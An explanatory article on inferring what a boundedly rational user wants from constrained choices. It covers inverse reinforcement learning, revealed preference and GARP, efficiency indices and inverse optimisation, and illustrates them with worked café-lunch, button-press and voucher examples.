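# Inferring what a user with limited rationality wants from constrained choices

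## What it means to infer a user's objective from choices

Inferring an objective from choices means working out what a person was trying to achieve from what they did. Economists do this when they estimate preferences from purchases, and cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's objectives. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to write the reward function by hand. The task is difficult because a choice depends on what the person could do, knew, remembered and had time to work out, as well as on what they wanted, and a record of choices alone does not separate these influences.

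Suppose an observer watches an office worker choose between two cafés for lunch over ten working days. The worker goes to the near café eight times and the far café twice. The obvious explanation is that the worker likes the near café more, but the same choices could also come from someone who would enjoy the far café more but thinks it is closed on most days, has only half an hour for lunch, or walks to the near café out of habit without ever comparing the two.

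*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a character who eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, on a map where a route to the café can pass the donut shop. A model that allowed for giving in to temptation put a probability of 0.59 on the character preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café, though the margin of seven points either way includes an even split. Agreement with human judges is also a fairly weak test, since the judges could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

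### The parts of the model

The user is the person whose choices the observer sees. For modelling purposes, the user is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible action. The environment is everything the user does not directly control. This includes the cafés and their opening hours, and possibly also the user's own body and memory, other people, and the observer itself.

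The objective is a hidden function that scores outcomes for the user. Economists tend to call it a utility function and computer scientists a reward function. A constraint is anything that limits what the user can choose, know, remember or compute, such as a short lunch break or a mistaken idea of the opening hours. The choice rule gives the probability of each action, given the objective, the constraints and the environment. The result is the user's policy, which describes what the user would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Ten lunches reveal only a small part of this policy and don't show, for example, what the user would do if the near café doubled its prices.

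Most of the formal work puts these parts into a Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the econometric and the machine-learning traditions and find this same object underneath both. It has five ingredients:

- States, which are the situations the user can be in (at the desk at noon, standing outside a closed café).
- Actions, which are what the user can do in a state.
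- Transitions, which give the probability of each next state after an action. Walking to the far café might lead to lunch nine times in ten and to a locked door once.
- Reward, a number for each state and action, which expresses the objective.
- A discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Any part of the past that matters must therefore go into the state. If the user dislikes eating at the same place two days running, the state has to include where the user ate yesterday.

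Discounting can already separate what a user picks from what the user enjoys. Let lunch at the near café be worth 5 and arrive after one ten-minute step, and let lunch at the far café be worth 6 and arrive after three. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the near café is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the moment of choosing and the far café 0.9³ × 6, or about 4.37. The user goes to the near café despite scoring the other lunch higher. At a discount factor of 0.95 the values are 4.75 and about 5.14, and the user walks. (Rawat and Rust write the discount factor as beta. Below, beta always means something else, the number that says how reliably a user picks the better option.)

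Barring exact ties, a user who maximises perfectly takes the same best action every time they are in a given state. If all ten lunchtimes were the same state, such a user would have gone to the same café every day. Econometricians usually explain variation in choices, as Rawat and Rust describe, by saying that the analyst sees only part of the state the user sees. Perhaps the sun was out on two of the days. The alternative is to treat the choice itself as noisy, most often through the Boltzmann rule, which makes better options more probable but never certain. Both accounts can produce a split of eight to two, but on the econometric account the two trips to the far café were not mistakes.

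### The general formula

With these parts in place, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(objective, constraints | choices, environment) ∝ P(objective) × P(constraints) × ∏ P(choice | history, objective, constraints, environment)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each combination of objective and constraints given the observed choices. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the modeller computes the right side for every combination and then rescales the results to sum to one.

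P(objective) is the prior, the probability of an objective before any choices are observed. It has to come from a source other than the ten lunches, such as what other office workers like. P(constraints) is the corresponding prior over the user's limits and beliefs. Multiplying the two priors assumes that objectives and constraints are independent, which is convenient but sometimes false. For example, somebody who loves the far café has probably learned its opening hours. In that case the modeller needs a joint prior over objectives and constraints.

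The symbol ∏ means multiplying one factor for each observed choice. Each factor is the probability, under the choice rule, that the user would do what they did that day, given the objective, the constraints and the history. The history is included because earlier events can change later choices, and this is how the model accounts for habit. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a simpler product without the history. It justifies this by assuming that the observed person follows a fixed policy that does not shift with past actions and observations, and that they are already pursuing reward rather than exploring. Neither assumption is safe in the lunch example, because the two trips to the far café could have been a new employee trying the place out.

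The environment matters in each factor because a choice is informative only relative to what else was possible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. When a solid wall stood in the way and the dot went round it, participants rated two of the goals about equally likely, since the detour was roughly the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, they rated one of those two goals much less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone through the gap.

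The café example shows how much the constraints can matter. Suppose the user prefers either the near café or the far one, and either has a free lunch hour or is short of time throughout the ten days. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a user with a free hour picks the preferred café with probability 0.8. A user short of time picks the near café with probability 0.95 if they prefer it and 0.7 if they prefer the far one. For each combination of objective and constraint, the probability of the ten observed choices is p⁸ × (1 − p)², where p is the daily probability of choosing the near café.

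| Objective and constraint | p | Probability of the ten days | Posterior if shortage of time has prior 50% | Posterior if shortage of time has prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes near, free hour | 0.80 | 0.00671 | 49% | 20% |
| Likes near, short of time | 0.95 | 0.00166 | 12% | 19% |
| Likes far, free hour | 0.20 | 0.0000016 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Likes far, short of time | 0.70 | 0.00519 | 38% | 61% |

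A modeller who assumes the user has a free hour compares only the two free-hour rows, and the evidence then favours "likes near" by 4,096 to 1. If the modeller allows that the user may be short of time, with even prior odds on everything, the probability that the user prefers the near café falls to about 62%. Raising the prior probability of a short lunch break to 80% makes the far café the more likely preference, with probability 61%. All three calculations use the same ten lunches. More lunches would not necessarily resolve the ambiguity, and formal results identify what behaviour alone can never distinguish.

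### Where the problem comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. In his theory, someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could afford another reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, they must never buy the second when they can afford the first. Under a strict reading, the café record breaks this rule, because the user chose each café on days when the other was apparently available. Either the options differed in some way the observer missed, the user is indifferent, the user's preferences changed, or strict consistency is too demanding a standard for people.

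Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have limited information and limited capacity to calculate, and often settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He called this bounded rationality. It makes objectives harder to infer from choices, because the user may not have chosen the best option even by their own standards.

Machine learning came to the problem through reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise a reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour in varied circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell presented methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).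 They started with the most favourable case, in which behaviour is optimal and the observer knows the entire policy, and found that a large set of reward functions fitted even then. From that set, they chose a reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from inferior ones. Ramachandran and Amir instead kept all the candidates and gave each a probability, as in the formula above.

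Cognitive scientists reached almost the same mathematics while studying how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated an onlooker as someone who runs a model of rational planning in reverse, hence the name inverse planning. Their 2009 paper opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand, and Baker and colleagues built a separate model for each possibility. This research is evidence about how people attribute goals, but it does not establish that they attribute them correctly.

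### Why prediction alone is not enough

If the only aim is to guess tomorrow's lunch and nothing changes overnight, it is enough to predict the near café with 80% probability. Copying observed behaviour in this way has the advantage of not assuming that the user is rational or even has an objective.

Suppose the office moves next door to the far café, so that the distances swap. A rule copied from the user's past behaviour can't be used to predict where they will go now, because the record does not show whether they were choosing that particular café or simply the closest one. The fitted model can. Using the even-odds posterior from the table, and applying the old 0.95 and 0.7 to the café that is now closer, it gives a probability of about 45% that the user goes back to the old favourite. Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task, since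 one can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. For a user with limits, the inferred constraints have to be carried over too, because the 45% depends on them as much as on the objective, and predictions from the objective alone would be wrong.

Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so there is little historical evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A forecast of car sales alone could not show that people would be better off. That conclusion requires some account of what the owners want, and any errors in that account carry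 over to the conclusion.

People can also act completely against their own welfare. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict almost perfectly when this person will next smoke and still be wrong about what they value, so a system that used the model to help them would presumably offer cigarettes.

Finding the right explanation for a choice matters most when the goal is to help the user. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. An assistant for the office worker would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the worker wrongly believes the far café is closed, the assistant can help by mentioning its opening hours. If the worker is short of time,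 it can help by ordering ahead. If the worker simply prefers the near café, no help is needed, and repeated suggestions to try the other one would be a nuisance.

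## Deciding what belongs to the user and what to the environment

Before multiplying the probabilities of a user's choices, a modeller has to decide what counts as a choice. The office worker's arrival at the near café depends on the worker's decision, legs and memory of the route, and on the traffic lights. The arrival is evidence of what the worker wants only to the extent that it resulted from the decision.

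### The control rule

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assigns to the environment anything that the decision maker cannot change arbitrarily (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). By this rule, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are part of the environment. For example, a person can decide to reach for a cup but can't decide how steady their hand will be.

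The boundary marks the limit of the user's control, and the user may know a lot about what lies beyond it. In Sutton and Barto's example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The far café's opening hours are likewise part of the environment, even if the office worker knows them by heart. A user can also control something without being aware of it. *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), a textbook chapter on how people use computers, treats even the press of a button as a choice, since a person can vary its force and timing without being conscious of any options.

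Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the decision maker, although the person's own body presumably computes it. The reward defines the task, and someone who could change it at will would no longer have a task to solve. The worker can choose the far café but can't choose to enjoy its food. This convention is useful for inference because it treats the objective as fixed, so an observer can try to estimate it.

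The rule does not settle how fine-grained the actions should be. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the twitches of the driver's muscles, the forces on the tyres, or the choice of where to go. Sutton and Barto suggest elsewhere in the chapter that the answer depends on the purpose, and that choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. To infer where a driver wants to go, a modeller would treat the turns taken at junctions as actions and the muscle twitches as part of the environment.

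### Two maps

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, give the division a precise form. The user, as before, maps the history of observations and actions to action probabilities. The environment is a map from the history and the latest action to a probability for each possible next observation. The two take turns, so the probability of a whole record is a product:

P(record) = P(first observation) × ∏ user(action | history) × environment(next observation | history, action)

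If the worker sets out for the far café and finds the door locked, setting out contributes a user factor and the locked door an environment factor. The user's map is about as general as it could be. Lewis and colleagues point out that it covers even people who learn, because the history is among its inputs. The map therefore involves no assumption about rationality until the modeller restricts it by adding an objective, constraints and a choice rule.

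If the modeller already knows how the environment works, its factors are the same under every candidate objective, and they cancel when the modeller rescales the posterior. The locked door is then no evidence about the worker's taste in food, while the walk to it is. Things are less tidy when the observer sees only what comes out on the far side of the boundary, such as a letter on a screen and not the command to the finger. In that case the modeller has to add up the ways in which the event could have come about:

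P(recorded event | history) = Σ user(action | history) × P(recorded event | history, action)

The looser the link between the action and the event, the less each event reveals about the user.

### Muscles, eyes, memory, habits, interfaces and money

Since Simon's early work, theories of bounded rationality have separated the decision maker's own limits from those of the surroundings. *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020) describes this separation as far from easy. The term "task environment" has made it harder. According to *Lifeworld Analysis*, the term came to mean, in the work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, the formal structure of choices and outcomes that a problem solver searches, which blurs the line between the decision maker and the surroundings. The control rule resolves some of the doubtful cases clearly and others only partly.

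Muscles clearly belong to the environment. *Cognition and Emotion* (2010) puts the body there too, but as a very special part, since the cognitive system dies when its body stops working. The body is also special in the formalism of *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025), where adding a movable joint changes the set of commands an agent can issue as well as the positions it can take up. Nothing in the model relates the new set of positions to the old one. So if a user breaks a wrist, a modeller can't just keep the old policy and make the hand weaker, because some of the old commands no longer exist.

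People decide where to look, so that choice belongs to the user, but they can't widen the small area in which they see sharply, so that limit belongs to the environment. Hornbæk and colleagues model a search for "Print" in a menu this way. Each action is a decision about which item to look at next. Finding the target earns a reward of, say, 100, and looking at a wrong item subtracts 1. In such a model, a user can miss a command without having rejected it, because they never looked at it.

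Memory also divides between user and environment. A person can't recall a fact just by deciding to, but can rehearse it or write it down. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) allows the memory update to be either a fixed function, which amounts to environment, or a rule the agent chooses. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, keep memory decay separate from the choice of action. If memory is part of the environment, the user's map takes in only the history the user still remembers, which may differ from the observer's complete log.

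The interface is part of the environment, but most records of behaviour come from it. Hornbæk and colleagues compare a cursor in a menu to an ant on a beach, whose path winds in large part because of bumps in the sand. On a phone with autocorrection, the finished text is partly the user's and partly the software's guess, so a modeller who wants evidence about the user should log the key presses. Users also adjust to the software. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, report that people type faster when autocorrection works well and they care less about errors.

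A user's bank balance belongs to the environment, since nobody can raise it just by deciding to, while spending is an action. The balance does depend on earlier spending, though. If the worker can't afford the far café today because they bought a concert ticket last week, today's lunch is weak evidence about their food preferences, and the ticket is evidence about how much they value concerts. Other people and the observing system also belong to the environment, even though they may react to what the user does.

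Habits fit the rule badly because control over them comes in degrees. The worker who walks to the near café without thinking could turn round on any particular day, but could not end the habit just by deciding to. One way to model this is based on Sutton and Barto's remark that a complicated robot may contain several agents, where a high-level agent's decisions form part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. In this model, the worker decides to go out for lunch and the habit determines the route. The model does not settle whether the habit belongs to the user or to the environment.

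### Cognitive limits as a setting to which the user adapts

When someone falls short of ideal behaviour, psychologists often attribute the shortfall to mental machinery that only approximates the ideal. Lewis and colleagues instead build the machinery into the definition of the best behaviour, an approach they call computational rationality. The modeller specifies a bounded machine, which has a set of possible observations, a set of possible actions and a set of programs that it can run. The modeller also specifies the environments to which the user has adapted and a utility function that scores whole histories. The prediction is the behaviour of the best program:

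best program = the program, among those the machine can run, with the highest expected utility in those environments

The machine may include memory limits, noise in the senses or muscles, and the time taken by elementary mental steps. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) describes such bounds as defining the space of possible policies. Lewis and colleagues count the machine as part of the agent and use "environment" only for the task. Under the control rule, however, the machine counts as part of the environment, because the program can't alter it. The calculation is the same either way, since the search varies only the program.

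One example from Howes and colleagues is an experiment in which people respond aloud to the pitch of a tone and by hand to a visual pattern. Participants earn more points for being quick but lose points if the hand responds before the voice. The duration of each mental step varies from trial to trial, so someone who aims for the smallest possible interval between the two responses will sometimes get the order wrong. Participants therefore score higher if they delay the hand slightly. An observer who ignored this variation would think they were giving away points and might infer that they like going slowly, but someone who cared only about points would wait just as long. Howes and colleagues worked out the best timing separately for two theories of how the mind works, one in which it selects a single response at a time and one in which it can select several at once.

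*Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) applies the idea to people using computers. It assumes that users do what is best for them, given their cognitive limits and experience of the task. Experience matters because a person may have adapted to a setting that no longer exists. Suppose the office worker spent five years in a job with a half-hour lunch break and now has a new job with a full hour. Going to the near café was the best policy in the old job, and the habit may persist for months in the new one. A modeller who looked only at the present lunch hour would mistake the habit for a preference.

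Lewis and colleagues treat the optimisation as the theorist's calculation, which stands in for learning, instruction or evolution, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. They also admit that a different machine or a different set of past environments might fit the same behaviour. As a safeguard, they suggest that a modeller should claim evidence for a bound only if the explanation without that bound fails.

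An unknown objective adds a further difficulty. In the tone experiment, the researchers set the payoffs, assumed that the participants adopted them, and derived the best program from them without consulting the responses they wanted to explain. Someone inferring a hidden objective has no payoff table and must adjust the utility function and the machine together until the two fit the choices, so they lose most of the protection that the original procedure offers. Successes in experiments with known payoffs therefore only indirectly support using the framework to infer what somebody wants. Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, draw on a decade of such work and call the modelling decisions "tangled processes rife with pitfalls".

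Some of the confusion comes from terminology. Shi and colleagues use "cognitive environment" for the error-prone machinery around the part of the mind that makes decisions. In *Modeling Rational Adaptation of Visual Search to Hierarchical Structures* (2024), an "internal environment" interacts with the external one. Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, use "internal environment" for a person's mental picture of the world, in which an action can seem possible when it isn't. A faulty mental picture leads a user to choose the wrong action, whereas a shaky hand causes an error in carrying out the right one.

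### One hundred button presses

Suppose a user faces two buttons, A and B, and presses A 90 times and B 10 times. What this implies about the user's preference depends on what caused the ten presses of B.

The first modeller treats every press as the user's choice and applies the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta × value). The odds of A over B are exp(beta × gap), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. With beta at 1 and odds of 9 to 1, the best estimate of the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. On this reading, the user prefers A, but by a modest enough margin to pick B one time in ten.

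Now suppose the hand belongs to the environment and presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever button the user aims at. If the user aims at A with probability q, the probability of recording A is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. This equals 90% only if q is 1, so the user always aims at A and all ten presses of B are slips.

| Slip rate of the hand | Share of presses aimed at A | Best estimate of the gap, beta 1 |
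|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 94% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 100% | no finite value |

With a slip rate of 10%, the best fit is a user who always aims at A, which under the Boltzmann rule requires an infinite gap. The data therefore set only a lower bound on the gap. With a gap of 2.2, the user would aim at A 90% of the time, and slips would reduce the recorded share to 82%. That makes the observed presses about 12 times less probable than if the user always aimed at A. A gap of 4 makes them only about 10% less probable, and larger gaps all fit almost equally well. If the modeller discards every gap that makes the data at least ten times less probable than the best fit does, the smallest remaining gap is about 2.25, close to the 2.2 estimated by the model without slips.

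Changing the stakes could show which model is right, but more presses of the same kind would not. Doubling the gap to 4.4 would raise the share of A to nearly 99% if the presses of B were choices, but would leave it at 90% if they were slips that happen a fixed 10% of the time. The modeller could also ask the user to press a marked button and count the misses, which measures the slip rate directly because the modeller knows which button the user is trying to press.

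Both tests assume that the slip rate is constant, but it may not be. Shi and colleagues argue that typists almost always have some control over how often they slip, because they can slow down and watch more closely. They model the rate of accidental double taps and of keys struck in the wrong order as 1 − exp(−kv), where v is finger speed and k is a constant. By that formula, a typist who makes such slips on 10% of presses would make them on about 5% at half the speed. Raising the stakes could therefore reduce the presses of B even if every one was a slip.

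It is better to treat the relation between speed and error as part of the environment, and the choice of speed as the user's. The ten presses of B are then no evidence that the user prefers B, but they do show how much accuracy the user was willing to give up for speed. Someone writing a quick message, for example, may not care about typos.

### How narrow the user should be

Defining the user narrowly is attractive mainly because fewer errors are mistaken for wishes. Shi and colleagues cite research on people with Parkinson's disease, who insert, swap and omit significantly more letters than others when typing, which the researchers attributed to hand tremor. A model that didn't separate the hand from the user would have to treat those errors as things the typist wanted to some degree. A keyboard that adapted to this model might start suggesting the misspellings.

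The same move becomes hazardous when it removes a habit from the user. Take the ten lunches again, eight at the near café and two at the far one, and suppose that on some days habit carries the worker to the near café before any comparison. If the habit counts as part of the environment, only the other days are evidence of what the worker wants. If habit operates on 60% of days, the expected record is six automatic trips to the near café and four real choices, which must have split two and two, implying that the worker is indifferent. If it operates on 70% of days, there are three real choices, and two of them went to the far café. Under the Boltzmann rule with beta 1, the estimated gap in favour of the near café falls from ln 4, or about 1.4, with no habit to 0 with the 60% habit and about −0.7 with the 70% habit.

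In the button example, slips of the hand went in both directions, so accounting for them could only strengthen the inferred preference. Accounting for a habit that always pulls in one direction can reverse it. Ten lunches alone aren't enough to determine how strong the habit is, so a modeller who can assume any strength can infer whichever preference they like.

Even a precise measurement of the habit wouldn't settle whether it belongs to the user or the environment. The worker may value having a regular place where the staff know their order, in which case the habit is part of what they want and the modeller has wrongly left it out. Compulsions are even harder to assign. The smoker who wishes to quit can perhaps refuse any single cigarette but not all of them. The inferred objective is quitting if the craving counts as part of the environment, and smoking if it counts as part of the user.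 The control rule doesn't settle which is right. Read strictly, "cannot change arbitrarily" would also assign a person's temperament and most of their character to the environment, leaving very little to identify the user as that person.

Defining the user narrowly also makes a theory of what they want harder to refute. If a modeller can attribute every action that doesn't fit to the environment, the inferred objective will be whatever the modeller thought the user ought to want. It seems reasonable to require independent evidence before attributing any behaviour to the environment, such as slips that occur at the same rate when the user's aim is known. Tremor can meet that standard fairly easily, but habits and compulsions often can't. Where the inferred preference reverses depending on where the boundary is drawn, the modeller should report both answers and the assumption behind each.

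### Whether the boundary exists

The two maps assume that there is a user separate from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant challenge this assumption in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy, by contrast, acts in the real world, which contains her. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she has to think about, can change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

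Users, like Emmy, are physically part of their environment. The coffee the office worker drinks at lunch changes the brain that will make the afternoon's decisions, and nothing in the physics of the nerve between brain and hand marks where the person ends. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine two copies of Emmy with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one copy should act as if her decisions control both. They note that the answer may depend on how one draws the boundary around "yourself", a choice that would not exist if the world itself determined the boundary.

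The objection is right about the physics, but it is less of a problem for an observer than for Emmy. She must compare actions while being part of the world that determines which one she takes, so it is unclear what it means for her to consider the others. An observer modelling someone else can calculate within the model what would follow from pressing A or B. For this purpose, the boundary between user and environment is a modelling choice, which the observer can judge by how well the model predicts what happens when something on one side changes. Suppose the designer makes the two buttons much larger. Most of the ten presses of B should disappear if the hand caused them, but they should continue if the user wanted B one time in ten.

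The test depends on the change because, if everything stays the same, a modeller can treat the hand as part of a wider user who presses A with probability 0.9, and no record can be used to tell the two models apart. The available evidence on where to put the boundary is also indirect. Shi and colleagues found that a typing model with faults of memory and perception as well as of the finger reproduced the main features of real error patterns, including those of elderly users and people with Parkinson's, while its predecessor reproduced only a small subset. This is good evidence for including those faults, but it doesn't compare two places to put the boundary, since the predecessor had fewer kinds of fault.

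A boundary that predicts well may also stop doing so. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its surroundings and understands them better. A beginner at the keyboard decides on each key, whereas a practised typist decides on words and presses the keys without thinking about each one. When a beginner types a wrong letter, it may be a wrong decision, but after six months of practice the same error is more likely to be a slip.

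## Listing the options the user really had

After deciding which actions are the user's own, a modeller has to list the alternatives to each one, because a choice shows a preference only over what was available. Economists have defined these alternatives most exactly for shopping, where prices and a budget determine what else a buyer could have bought.

### Budgets and contradictions

Suppose the office worker has five lunch vouchers a week. In the first week, a meal costs one voucher at the near café and two at the far one, and the worker spends all five on one near lunch and two far ones. In the second week, the prices swap, and the worker spends all five on two near lunches and one far one. With the near café listed first, the worker bought the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and the bundle (2, 1) at prices (2, 1).

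In the first week, the bundle (2, 1) would have cost 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 vouchers. The worker could afford it but bought (1, 2), which reveals a preference for (1, 2) in Samuelson's sense. The preference is strict because the cheaper bundle would have left a voucher towards another lunch. In the second week, (1, 2) would have cost 4 vouchers, so by the same reasoning the worker strictly prefers (2, 1). No fixed objective under which more lunches are always better can produce both purchases.

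The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that involve several purchases. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the prices at observation k and x<sub>k</sub> the bundle bought, so p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>k</sub> is the amount spent. Bundle x<sub>k</sub> is revealed preferred to x<sub>s</sub> if p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>k</sub> ≥ p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>s</sub>, and strictly so if the left side is larger. Under GARP, if a chain of these preferences leads from one bundle to another, the last bundle cannot be strictly revealed preferred to the first.

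In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the condition under which some objective explains a finite set of purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states the theorem in a form that a computer can check. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers U<sub>k</sub> and positive numbers λ<sub>k</sub> such that, for every pair of observations,

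U<sub>s</sub> − U<sub>k</sub> ≤ λ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>·(x<sub>s</sub> − x<sub>k</sub>)

Here U<sub>k</sub> is the utility of bundle k, and λ<sub>k</sub> is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at the time. The inequality caps how much better bundle s can be than bundle k, given the difference in cost. For the worker's two weeks it gives U<sub>2</sub> − U<sub>1</sub> ≤ −λ<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>2</sub> ≤ −λ<sub>2</sub>. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

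Had the worker bought (3, 1) in the first week and (1, 3) in the second, each bundle would have cost 7 in the other week and there would be no contradiction. The inequalities then hold with both utilities at 0 and both λs at 1, and Afriat's construction turns these numbers into an objective. If a is the number of near lunches and b the number of far lunches, the score is the smaller of a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5. Both purchases score 0, and nothing the worker could afford in either week scores higher. As Krishnamurthy points out, any increasing transformation of a fitting utility also fits, so the scores rank the bundles but don't measure how strongly the worker prefers one to another.

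GARP tests the modeller's list of options as much as it tests the user. If the near café was closed for four days of the first week, the worker could not have had two lunches there, and the original contradiction disappears. Passing the test also proves little, because a worker who wrongly believes that the far café has shut down, and so spends every voucher at the near one, still satisfies GARP.

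### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Few real buyers are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how far a record is from satisfying GARP. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. Economists multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before comparing bundles, so x<sub>k</sub> counts as revealed preferred to x<sub>s</sub> only if e × p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>k</sub> ≥ p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>s</sub>. The index is the largest e that leaves no contradiction. The worker spent 5 each week when the other bundle cost 4, so the contradiction remains while 5e is more than 4, and the index is 0.8.

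Most empirical papers take a score of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a level of welfare the buyer could have reached for less, whereas no utility function is compatible with the choices. He prefers a narrower reading. In the voucher example, the worker bought each bundle for 5 vouchers in a week when the other cost 4. So whatever the worker's objective, in at least one week they could have done as well for 20% less, and under the best-fitting objective no week is worse than that. They may have wasted nothing in the other week, in which case they wasted one voucher in ten overall.

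The index is also a poor way to compare people. Echenique describes two buyers who each have two sets of tastes. Alice acts on the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period, yet both score 0.8. There is also no principled pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes both the index and an alternative, which is to calculate how much money a trader could extract from the buyer's inconsistency. A trader who bought each of the worker's bundles in the week it cost 4 and sold it to them in the week they paid 5 would gain two vouchers out of ten. This measure has a plain monetary meaning, but like Afriat's index, it doesn't show which purchase was the mistake.

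### Working backwards from a constrained problem

Inverse optimisation handles budgets and other kinds of constraint. It treats the user as solving an optimisation problem and looks for the objective that best explains the solutions. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) traces the idea to a 1992 study that used travellers' routes to infer how burdensome they found different parts of a network.

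Suppose vouchers no longer limit the worker's choice, but the worker has five lunches a week and eight half-hours to spend on them. A near lunch takes one half-hour and a far lunch takes two. The worker has two near lunches and three far ones, which uses up both allowances. Let a near lunch be worth 1 and a far lunch v. The worker's week is worth 2 + 3v, compared with 5 for five near lunches and 4v for four far lunches and a day without lunch. The worker's choice is the best available if v is between 1 and 2, and the record can't narrow v any further.

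An observer who didn't know about the time limit would infer that the user was indifferent between the cafés, when the user probably preferred the far one. If the only limit were five lunches, anyone who valued far lunches more would have eaten all five at the far café, and anyone who valued them less would have eaten none there. A mixture would be optimal only if v were exactly 1.

Errors in the record can cause the same problem. If the observer knows both limits but miscounts one lunch, recording three near and two far, v = 1 is again the only value that fits. Gupta and Zhang warn that noise often shrinks the set of fitting objectives in this way, making the estimate look more precise than it is. They first clean the data, using repeated observations of the same situation and assuming the true solution is at a corner of the feasible region, where limits meet. They then find the objectives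 that fit the cleaned data and choose the one closest to a prior guess.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, instead let the user fall short of the best. Their "suboptimality loss" is the gap between the best value available and the value of what the user did, both measured by the candidate objective. With v = 1.5, for example, the best week is worth 6.5 and a week of three near lunches and two far is worth 6, so the loss is 0.5. For a user with bounded rationality, who accepts anything within δ of the best, they subtract the tolerance:

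loss = max(best value − value of the choice − δ, 0)

If δ is 0.5, the week of three near lunches no longer counts against v = 1.5.

Errors in the record and a user's limited rationality can produce the same data, but they call for different predictions. The observer should predict the ideal week if the record is wrong, but more decent weeks if the worker settles for a decent week. In either case the data may be unrepresentative, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues pick the objective with the smallest worst-case loss over all probability distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded one.

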